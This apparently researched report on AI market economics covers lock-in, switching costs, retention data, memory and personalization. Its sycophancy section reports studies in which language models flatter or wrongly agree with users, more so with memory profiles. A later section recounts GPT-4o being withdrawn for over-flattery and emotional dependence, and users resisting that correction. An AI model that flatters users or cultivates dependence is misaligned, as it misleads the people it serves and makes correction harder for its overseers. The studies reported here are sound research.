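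Giving the model away is much riskier for a developer that sells little else. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a smaller model in August 2026 under a license that lets anyone use it. Two days later it released its flagship, but required any company with more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months to pass a Z.ai security review before selling access. The rule applies to the large cloud companies, which could most easily undercut Z.ai with its own model. Cheap open models hold down prices only while someone has a reason to fund the next one, and Peterson warns that open releases may not continue, especially if the companies behind them catch up with the frontier.

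### Refusing to supply a rival

Developers that sell their own products often supply models to competing products too. Suppose developer A earns $1 per million tokens from an independent coding tool and $3 when the same customers use A's own tool. If A stops supplying the independent tool, it loses the $1 on all of that tool's customers but earns $3 on those who move to its own, so refusing is profitable if more than a third move. But if developer B has an equally good model, the independent tool can switch to B, and few customers will leave. A developer can therefore profit from refusing only while its model is better than its competitors' models.

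After Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on August 28, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on November 12, 2026, and would not provide its forthcoming Astra model. Tunguz wrote that the cutoff took place, but OpenAI extended the deadline when the date arrived, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra.

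OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms. It noted that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had violated them. It also said it had greater responsibility for how customers used a model as capable as Astra. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. The December agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, which fits OpenAI's explanation.

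A refusal would probably have won OpenAI few customers anyway. Tunguz puts OpenAI's models at about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic and adds that Anthropic increased Cursor's supply of Claude on the day of the notice. Cursor had also released a model with SpaceX's AI division in July. A smaller company that had built its product on one developer's model would be more exposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, points out that European rules on switching cloud providers would not help such a company, because they protect only customers who choose to leave a provider.

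### Who else might keep the profit

SemiAnalysis thinks developers can earn high margins from inference itself. It estimates that their inference margins rose from under 40 percent to over 70 percent while the average price of tokens fell sharply, because newer chips produced tokens much more cheaply. If a price fell from $5 to $2.50, for example, the cost would have had to fall from $3 to about 75 cents. In Bertrand's market, competing developers would have passed that whole saving on to customers. SemiAnalysis expects chips and electricity to stay scarce through at least 2027, according to a summary in DeLong's newsletter, so developers can base prices on what the work is worth rather than what it costs.

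The margins are good evidence against a price war today, but they don't show that developers will keep the profits from scarcity. When a developer's lease on its chips runs out, the owner can raise the rent. Others also have plenty of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Long contracts protect a developer from higher rents but commit it to keep paying if the shortage ends. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over about a decade, roughly 80 percent of which it can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity.

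The economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to companies that apply the models. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about where the profits will be, but reply that developers can apply the models themselves. Developers can do this more easily in an office than in a laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing one protein system by 40 percent, but Ginkgo ran the experiments in its automated laboratory and sells the resulting product. The robotics company Figure decided it needed to develop its own models because OpenAI's interests were too broad. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's view therefore looks strongest where using AI requires equipment or expertise that a developer can't easily acquire.

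The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the market to split in two. Customers at the forefront of their fields would pay high prices for products built on the best closed models, and everyone else would use open ones. The wide gap between the prices of Fable 5.2 and Ergo is already consistent with this. Lambert also predicts that the leading developers will let their sales of model access decline to protect their own products. That would amount to gradually refusing to supply rivals, which makes sense for a developer with a lasting lead. OpenAI's December agreement is evidence against this prediction, since it made Astra available in a competitor's tool.

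One developer could also gain a permanent lead. SemiAnalysis considers it possible that Anthropic will become the first company worth $6 trillion. A more extreme possibility is that a developer's AI improves itself so quickly that no rival can catch up. Narayanan and Kapur call this highly implausible, but they were writing in July 2026, before OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on short research tasks had doubled between March and October. Developers' leads were still shrinking in the market data through October. The history of the six industries is a poor guide to self-improving AI. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, but none of those industries had a product that could do the designing by itself.

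### Blame and outside checks

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant from an independent firm that uses A's model. If the assistant loses appointments, the hospital complains to that firm, and A may never find out. If A sells the assistant itself, it can see the whole task, it receives the complaint, and the failed product carries its name. A then has the information and the incentive to fix problems that customers notice. This arrangement does less to protect people outside the sale, such as the victims of a scam, although the public may blame a well-known company more.

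But independent firms also check developers' work. Because Harvey had the expertise to test models on legal tasks and could move its business elsewhere, it found that several beat its original system. A developer selling its own legal assistant would have little reason to publish the same comparison if a rival's model won. It could also fix a serious flaw without telling anyone. Still, a firm that depends on a developer's model may hesitate to publicize that developer's failures if the developer can cut off its access.

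Having many products would not necessarily provide that check. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that competing models may rely on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distributor, and that a firm is not very independent if its supplier is also its main competitor. The traffic data that helps a developer catch misuse can also weaken such firms, because it shows the developer which of their products are worth copying.

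Blame for mistakes also does less harm to a developer whose customers can't easily leave. A hospital that has built its scheduling, records and staff training around A's assistant may complain about the assistant's mistakes and still renew the contract.

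## Switching costs and how sellers treat customers who cannot easily leave

A switching cost is the money, time, data and habits a customer loses by changing supplier. The hospital that built its records and staff training around A's assistant has a large one. Economists call customers locked in when their switching cost exceeds what they would gain from a better or cheaper rival. Lock-in lets a seller charge more, and it can also let the seller keep customers despite offering a less safe product.

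### A cheap start and an expensive renewal

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer equally good assistants that cost $10 per customer per period to supply. Customers buy for two periods, and switching sellers between periods costs them $6. Both sellers can give new customers a special price.

In the second period, B cannot profitably charge A's customers less than $10. A customer who switches at that price also bears the $6 switching cost, so moving costs $16 in all. A can therefore charge just under $16 and earn almost $6 on each customer.

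In the first period, both sellers know that a new customer will be worth $6 later, so each is willing to lose up to $6 now to win the customer. They undercut each other until the entry price reaches $4. The customer pays $4 and then $16, a total of $20, which equals the cost of two periods. With a cost of c per period and a switching cost of s, the prices are c − s and then c + s, so the total is 2c regardless of s. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes introductory offers as competition for later power over the same buyers.

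The total can exceed $20 under less simple assumptions. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) analyzes two sellers with somewhat different products and buyers who look ahead. These buyers realize that a seller with many customers will charge more later, so a low entry price attracts fewer of them. Sellers therefore have less reason to cut the entry price, and prices can be higher in both periods than without switching costs.

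Farrell and Shapiro (1988), in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs*, consider a market where new buyers keep arriving. Suppose seller A has 100 locked-in customers and must charge everyone the same price. At $16, it earns $600 a period. To win new buyers, it would have to match a new seller's price of about $10, which would eliminate the $600. A therefore keeps its old customers and leaves the new buyers to the new seller, so switching costs can encourage entry instead of blocking it.

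OpenRouter's traffic in 2026 looks a little like this. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62 percent of tokens in January to 23 percent in July. Traffic to those models nearly tripled over the same period, so existing customers may have stayed, but most of the growth went to other models. However, OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, and lower prices alone might explain the shift.

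### Raising the cost of leaving

Sellers can often raise the switching cost after a customer signs up. A developer might stop letting customers export saved work, or store a company's instructions in a format that only its own agents can read. If the cost of leaving rises from $6 to $9, A can charge $19 at renewal, and a customer who joined at $4 pays $23 in total.

If both sellers saw this coming, they would have competed harder at the start and offered an entry price of $1. The total would be $20 again, even if the customer suspected nothing. But competition doesn't protect the customer fully:

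- Making it harder to leave may cost money. If it costs A $1 per customer, each customer is worth $8 later instead of $9, and the entry price falls only to $2. The customer pays $21, and the extra dollar has gone into making the product worse.
- Entry prices can't go far below zero, because people would collect the payment and never use the service. With a switching cost of $14, the entry price would have to be minus $4 for the total to stay at $20. If it stops at zero, the customer pays $24. Many consumer assistants are already free to start, so their developers can compete for new users only by giving away more.

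A higher switching cost also keeps customers from moving to better models. Suppose A and B both charge $10, and B releases a model worth $8 more to one of A's customers than A's model. If switching costs $6, the customer gains $2 by moving, but if it costs $9, the customer stays with the worse model. These losses add up quickly in a market where the best model changes every few months.

### Dropping a safeguard

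A seller can also give locked-in customers less for the same price. Suppose A's contract with a hospital fixes the price at $10, which just covers A's costs. Those costs include $3 for a safeguard, such as a second check on drug doses, that the hospital values at $5. If A drops the safeguard, the hospital loses $5 in value. Leaving would cost it $6, so it stays, and A keeps the $3 as profit.

Competition for new customers again returns some of the gain. Each seller expects to save $3 later, so the entry price falls to $7. The hospital pays $17 over the two periods instead of $20 but loses a safeguard worth $5, leaving it $2 worse off. A lower entry price can fully offset a higher renewal price, which only moves money from the customer to the seller, but it can't fully offset the loss of the safeguard, because the hospital loses more than A saves.

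A would keep the safeguard if it could set any price. The hospital would pay up to $5 for the safeguard, and A can run it for $3, so A earns more by keeping it and charging just under $16. At that price the hospital is already close to leaving and would go if the safeguard disappeared. Lock-in therefore threatens safeguards mainly when the seller can't raise the price or when customers can't tell that a safeguard is gone. AI customers often can't tell, because a developer can change how a model behaves without changing anything the customer sees on the screen.

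Lock-in gives a developer room to pay for safeguards that protect outsiders rather than its customers, but no additional reason to do so. In the earlier example with two sellers at $2, A could not afford a ten-cent filter against scam messages because honest customers would leave. Locked-in customers would pay the extra ten cents. But a developer that lost money on cheap entry offers may need its later profits to recover those losses.

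### Customers who stop checking

The hospital in the example knew that its safeguard was gone. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a harder case, in which customers find problems only if they look for them.

In the model, a vendor sells an AI system to an organization, which can then pay to monitor it. A regulator can penalize the vendor for harm only if there is evidence. The vendor decides how much to do to prevent harm and how easy the system is to inspect. The organization buys only if the system is open enough to inspection to meet a minimum standard, such as a required set of documents.

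Evidence of a problem helps the organization only if it can use it to get a remedy, and a customer who can't leave has little bargaining power. Burnat and Davidson model this by dividing the organization's ability to recover its losses by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. At s = 9, the organization can recover a tenth of what it could if switching were free. It therefore monitors less, less evidence reaches the regulator, and the vendor does less to prevent harm. The vendor also never exceeds the minimum standard of openness, because doing so would cost money and increase its expected penalties.

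Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance. The vendor meets every visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

Their worked example starts from a 60 percent chance of harm if the vendor does nothing. Two equations determine the outcome:

m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ

Here m is the organization's monitoring, e is the vendor's effort to prevent harm, and Δ is the extra pressure from independent audits. The term exp(−0.2 − m) is the chance that no evidence turns up. In the first equation, monitoring rises when more harm remains and when switching costs are lower. In the second, the vendor's effort rises with monitoring and audits, up to 0.6, where no harm remains.

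| Switching cost (s) | Audit pressure (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Vendor's effort (e) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Making it much easier to leave, for example through rules on moving data and tools, cuts the chance of harm by about a quarter. But even with no switching cost, the equations still give a 21 percent chance of harm. In the last row, audits alone would eliminate the harm, since an audit pressure of 0.42 is enough at any switching cost. The main problem in this example is the shortage of evidence, and lock-in makes it worse. Burnat and Davidson likewise describe lock-in as an amplifier.

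Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers in their model for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The model also has only one vendor, so it leaves out competition for new customers and the damage a scandal does to a vendor's reputation. The model's most useful prediction is that as customers become more dependent on a vendor, the vendor's documentation will look as good as ever while its efforts to prevent harm decline. Burnat and Davidson suggest looking for this pattern in medical AI, credit scoring and public-sector hiring.

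### What ties a business to one model

Two technologies have removed some, but not all, of the costs businesses face when they switch models. One is routing software such as OpenRouter's. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. A company can write one connector for its sales records and use it with any assistant that supports MCP.

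- **Prompts and tests.** Companies word their instructions to suit one model and design tests around the mistakes it tends to make. Some also pay for a version trained on their own examples, which they may not be able to take elsewhere. Routing software can deliver the old instructions to a new model, but someone still has to check whether they work.
- **Agent state.** An agent halfway through a long job has notes, partial results and a record of what it has tried. If the company stores these in its own files, another agent can pick them up, and MCP can help it reach them. If they exist only in the developer's service, the new agent may have to start again.
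- **Integrations.** MCP removes much of the work of rewriting connectors. Taboga still counts MCP setups as a switching cost because they come with credentials and access policies. Coding agents such as Claude Code also have their own permissions and a place in the company's automated system for building and testing software.
- **Committed spending.** A company that has promised to spend $1 million this year and has used $600,000 loses $400,000 by leaving today, and nothing by leaving when the year ends. Software can't change that. But if the contract is with a cloud company that offers several developers' models, the customer may be able to switch models without breaking it.
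- **Staff habits.** Employees learn what an assistant does well and when to distrust it. They have to learn this again with a new one, however easily it connects.

Connecting to a rival's model is now cheap, but testing whether it works well enough is still expensive. Companies have to do some of that testing even if they stay with the same developer, because developers replace their models so often. Suppose retesting everything costs $40,000 on the same developer's next model and $60,000 on a rival's. Switching at the time of an upgrade then costs only $20,000 extra. A rival may therefore have its best chance of winning a business customer when the customer's current model is about to be retired.

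The savings from switching grow in proportion to use, but most of these costs don't. A $60,000 migration that halves an annual AI bill of more than $120,000 pays for itself within a year. Taboga cites the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and saved several million dollars. A hospital that uses few tokens but must check every change carefully has much less reason to switch.

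### What consumers do with their subscriptions

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on consumers. It analyzes 114 billion American credit and debit card transactions made by 174 million consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9 percent of consumers paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, nearly all of them on plans costing $30 a month or less.

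Between 20 and 45 percent of new subscribers were still paying the same AI company a year later. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) gives most of the figures for individual companies. The one-year figure for xAI and the higher one for Google come from *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese press report on the same study.

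| Company | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Google | not given | not given | not given | 20–25% |

Netflix and Spotify keep nearly 70 percent over a year, according to 凤凰网.

Nearly a quarter of OpenAI's new subscribers leave within a month, but about four fifths of those who stay six months also stay a year. Many of those who left early were probably trying the service out. Card records show which of them started paying a rival, but not whether the others went back to a free version or stopped using AI.

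Other data suggest that established subscribers are fairly loyal. YipitData, which analyzes emailed receipts, looked at people who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent of those who weren't also paying for Claude still had ChatGPT. Egan and colleagues' six-month figure for OpenAI is lower, at 55 percent, because they count from a customer's first payment, while YipitData's group includes people who had subscribed for years. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that PNC Bank also found little turnover and described subscriptions as "getting stickier".

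Rival releases draw subscribers away. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the other company's subscribers who start paying the releasing company rises by about 25 percent that month and 23 percent the next, according to Kitson. If 4 in 100 would normally do so, a 25 percent rise makes it 5. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 in February 2026, and its paying customers tripled between January and April. The new model may not have been the only reason. Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) reports that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February led to calls for a boycott and a jump in ChatGPT uninstalls.

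App-store data seem to point the other way. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes a study of seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, which found that major launches coincided with growth in the whole category and took few users directly from other assistants. Both findings can be true, because people can install a second free app without deleting the first, whereas a second subscription costs another $20 a month. The app data also end before Anthropic's surge.

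Egan and colleagues also estimate that a company that raised its price by 10 percent would lose 46 percent of its consumer demand, an elasticity of 4.6. On a $20 monthly plan, almost half of subscribers would leave over a $2 increase, so few of them can be strongly locked in. Under the standard formula, a seller charging its most profitable price earns a margin of one divided by the elasticity, or about 22 percent ($4.35 on a $20 plan). By comparison, Zhang and colleagues put the median margin for model access on OpenRouter at 73 percent.

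The 46 percent figure is an estimate from a model of how people choose among services, and no company has tested it. It may include people who would stop paying for AI altogether rather than switch. But other results from the same study also suggest that loyalty is weak. Consumers differ greatly in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer, and someone who likes OpenAI's service usually likes Anthropic's too.

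### Using more than one assistant

Multihoming means using several suppliers of the same kind of service at once. It makes it easier to leave any one of them, because the customer already has an account with another and knows how to use its service.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. That share was 51 percent among people who mainly used Claude and 38 percent among those who mainly used Gemini. Claude was the main assistant for just 7 percent of users overall but for 33 percent of those who used AI for coding. For many of these people, a second assistant is a specialist tool that may not readily replace the first.

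Paying for two services is also common. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* finds that between 31 and 48 percent of any AI brand's paying customers also pay OpenAI. YipitData followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. By the end of June 2026, about two thirds still paid for both, 24.7 percent had kept only Claude and 5 percent only ChatGPT, the market leader. Since these customers already had both services, they could drop either one without setting up a replacement.

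Egan and colleagues find that paying for several services has become less common as each company's models have become more capable. The services are now closer substitutes, so a second one adds less. This makes consumers more willing to leave for a better offer, but it also means more of them build up their habits and saved work with a single company, which could make leaving harder later.

Businesses use more than one model, as Demirer and colleagues found on Microsoft's cloud, although most firms there still relied mainly on one. Even a small account with a second developer can help when a contract comes up for renewal. If a firm that buys mainly from developer A has already tested developer B's model and approved it in a security review, it can credibly threaten to leave, so A can't charge as much as the full switching cost would otherwise allow.

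### How strong lock-in is now

Lock-in is weak for consumers who pay for AI, who respond strongly to price and often try more than one service. A developer that removed something they noticed and valued would probably lose many of them. Their ability to leave gives less protection to safeguards they never notice, because they won't know if one is removed.

Less is known about users of free versions, who far outnumber subscribers. ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen to 46.4 percent by the end of May 2026, Fortune reports, citing the research firm Sensor Tower. Much of that fall could come from new users choosing other assistants rather than existing users leaving. Habit probably matters more than price for free users, since rival assistants are free too. Assistants that remember more about each user could also be harder to leave.

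Lock-in is stronger for businesses, though nobody has measured it as carefully. Sellers of ordinary business software typically keep about 91 percent of their existing customers' revenue each year, according to Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, but no comparable figure exists for AI developers. But a company that calls a model through a router and checks the results automatically can switch developers within days, and many of OpenRouter's customers behave as if they can.

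A company is in a much weaker position if a developer's agents hold its working records and its contract runs for years. Such a customer has the least reason to look for faults it can't get fixed, so it is the most likely to get the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson describe. Few companies were in this position while developers sold mainly tokens, but more will be if "digital workers" become common.

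## Memory and personalization

Individual users also build up records with an assistant by talking to it. After a year, these may include details of their job, their family's allergies and the kind of answer they like. Personalization means using such stored data to adapt a model's answers to each user. It makes the assistant more useful, and the user would lose that benefit by switching to another.

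### How an assistant gets to know someone

Assistants personalize their answers in five main ways:

- They save individual facts, either because the user asks or because the software picks out something useful.
- They search past chats for passages that bear on a new question.
- They infer a profile, a summary of the user that the software keeps updating from many conversations.
- They follow standing instructions and a chosen personality. ChatGPT accepts 1,500 characters of instructions on its free plan and 5,000 on paid plans, according to Vonk (2026), in *Which AI assistant?* Users can also pick a tone, such as "Friendly".
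- They read connected accounts, such as email and calendars.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how ChatGPT saves facts from one chat and uses them in another. Suppose a father planning school lunches mentions that his daughter is allergic to peanuts. ChatGPT saves the allergy as a memory, separately from the chat. Two months later, he asks for a restaurant for her birthday without mentioning the allergy. The software looks for stored details that might improve the answer, finds the allergy and gives it to the model along with his question. The model may also add it to a web search. ChatGPT may list sources below the answer, but the list may not include everything that affected the answer.

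The model's trained parameters don't change. It can take the allergy into account only because the software includes the note in its input again. But if the father has left the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may also use the chat and the memory to train later models.

Removing the fact takes more work than adding it. The father has to delete the lunch chat, the saved memory, and any summary or file that mentions the allergy, because deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the others. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the allergy up less often but doesn't delete it.

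### Better answers and a higher cost of leaving

Suppose a woman asks her assistant 100 questions a month. Developer A's model gives new users a useful answer 80 percent of the time, but the information it has stored about her raises that to 90 percent. Developer B's model is better in general, at 84 percent for new users. It would start with no information about her and gain one percentage point for every 20 questions she asks, up to 94 percent.

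| Questions she has asked B | B's success rate | A's success rate | Useful answers gained or lost so far by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 90% | 0 |
| 120 | 90% | 90% | −3.6 |
| 200 | 94% | 90% | −2.0 |
| 250 | 94% | 90% | 0 |

She breaks even after two and a half months. If A releases a model as good as B's within two months, she never does. That could easily happen, because the median leading model on OpenRouter loses half its revenue share in 12 weeks. So she can sensibly stay with the weaker model, and if she tries B for only an afternoon, she may never find out that it is better. The same barrier to switching protects A if B's advantage is that its model is safer.

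The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* predicts that lasting advantage will come increasingly from "sustained understanding of individuals over time". The effect on paying consumers looks modest so far, since more than half of new subscribers leave within a year. In Zou's survey, people who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching cost of any group but still rated it 2.9 out of 5.

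### What users can take with them

In the example, an import that carried over six of the ten points would let B match A from the first question. Google and Meta now accept chat files from other services, and most major chatbots let users download their conversations, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

Google lets users upload chat archives of up to 5 gigabytes from other AI platforms and continue those conversations in Gemini (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). As of April 2026, Google did not offer this in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, or for work and school accounts. Google promoted the feature again in November in *ICYMI* (2026).

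Claude accepts a written summary instead. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt that asks their old assistant to list everything it has stored about them, and they paste the reply into Claude. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Users can also move memory, chats and skills (reusable instructions for a task) from Claude to ChatGPT, within limits that depend on their plan, device and account, according to 蘇 (2026), in *換AI不用重教一次！*

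Google and Anthropic have a reason to make it easy for users to switch to their assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of Zou's respondents, compared with 25 percent for Gemini and 7 percent for Claude, so both companies have more users to gain from ChatGPT than to lose to it.

Some things don't transfer well:

- A copied profile may be incomplete. OpenAI says its memory summary can leave out details that ChatGPT is able to draw on.
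- Users have to connect their email, files and other accounts again.
- The old model's manner stays behind, even if the new assistant receives every word of the old chats.

Moving chats to another service also creates another copy of private data, under a different company's rules. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. Users may want to transfer conversations about work but not about a health scare, and the import tools make it hard to choose. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit, has built a free program that flags sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude archive so users can remove them before importing the rest. The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* describes a common format for chat histories, which would help services read each other's files.

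### Memory makes many models more agreeable

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training on users' approval can encourage it, and memory can increase it after training is finished.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks and asked it an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no information about the student, with the student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile made from them. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong.

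| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a developer could reduce the problem by rewording the instruction.

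Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test at Meta with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages to draw unwarranted agreement, each tailored to a particular user, and sent them to 14 models. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before their message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't explain the increase. The effect was just as large when the stakes were high. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the effect shrank to about 4 points if the conversation was about science and mathematics and about 2 points if it was about the user.

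All 14 models became more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so the size of the problem depends heavily on how developers build their models. Neither experiment shows how often this happens in everyday use. The first had few participants, all students, and the second used invented people and messages chosen to provoke agreement.

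Memory also makes sycophancy harder for users to notice. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of agents with memory, points out that users no longer need to repeat a belief for it to affect an answer. Someone who said in March that a business plan couldn't fail may get an encouraging answer about a loan in June and not connect the two. *MemSyco-Bench* argues that an agent needs to judge whether a stored remark is evidence, background, out of date or irrelevant.

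These experiments did not test whether memory changes how often models refuse dangerous requests. Memory could make refusals more or less common. A stored note that the user is a nurse might make a model more willing to discuss lethal drug doses, even if the note is false, while a record of earlier suicidal thoughts might make it more careful.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. On August 7, 2025, it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested online under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users.

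*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. One person who used it in a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow". Another wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Many also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why people protested than of how many felt that way.

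The dispute continued after GPT-4o returned. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. In November, an OpenAI employee posted that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for. That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users couldn't. It could also represent many people, since 0.1 percent of 100 million daily users would be 100,000.

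Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* and found that they peaked around the model's final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 31 percent mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Only 11 percent mentioned personalized support or a shared history. Users kept their ChatGPT accounts when GPT-4o was retired, so many of them missed the model itself, which no import tool could have restored.

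### Why attachment makes a model harder to correct

A developer may need to withdraw a model because it gives dangerous advice or encourages unhealthy dependence. If users are attached to the model, the developer can lose subscriptions and goodwill by withdrawing it, especially when rivals offer equally capable alternatives. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond well to emotions can lead users to oppose its withdrawal.

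OpenAI's decision in August 2025 to restore GPT-4o within days of removing it is some evidence for this concern. Later that month the company said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, yet it kept offering GPT-4o to paying users until February 2026. Wu also found that 8 percent of the posts with clear content were mainly about changes such as model switching and safety mechanisms, so users resisted corrections to the model as well as its removal.

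But OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o, when few people still used it. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month cancelled because a model was withdrawn, the developer would lose $24 million a year, which a large company can afford. If 10 million cancelled, it would lose $2.4 billion a year, and would have a much stronger reason to delay the withdrawal or to decide that the fault wasn't serious.

Many of the protesters' complaints were reasonable, because people had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without warning. Lai concludes that preserving users' choice can matter as much as the quality of the replacement, which suggests that longer notice and a gradual transition would reduce resistance. This works well when a model is simply old, but a developer that discovers a dangerous fault may not have months to wait before withdrawing the model.

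OpenAI says feedback from users who were attached to an earlier model directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have more personality and let users adjust their warmth. A warmer model isn't necessarily more sycophantic. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 was the only one of the five models that didn't become significantly more agreeable when it had information about the user. But users may become attached to the new models too, and OpenAI would then face the same problem when it replaces them.

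Retiring a model from an app doesn't always end its use. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says GPT-4o remained available to programmers who build their own products on OpenAI's models. A developer that has released a model's weights can't withdraw the model at all.

### Privacy and trust

Personalization works best when people share a lot, but they worry about who will see it. Zou's survey asked people to choose between hypothetical subscriptions with different prices and privacy rules. The results imply that the average user would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, more than half the price of a typical $20 subscription. They would pay $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the amount for avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

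People often overstate what they would pay, and the respondents' behavior suggests they did so here. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their chats. Those who did know used more privacy tools, such as temporary chats and deleting their history, even after Zou accounted for differences in concern. A developer can therefore collect a lot of data from people who would object if they understood its policy.

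Privacy can also conflict with safety. When a user turns off ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI still allows limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations. That might help the company recognize a danger that no single message reveals, but it means turning off memory doesn't stop every use of earlier conversations.

Most users can't check how a company handles their data, so they have to rely on trust. Well-known companies start with an advantage. In Zou's survey, among people who had heard of an assistant but didn't use it, 60 percent put Gemini among their three most trusted and 54 percent put ChatGPT there, compared with 41 percent for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76 percent put it in their top three. Using Claude may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it, and the survey can't separate the two. If trust does come mainly from use,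 a less familiar developer has to persuade people to share private information before they have much reason to trust it.

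## What happens to a model trained to please users and bring them back

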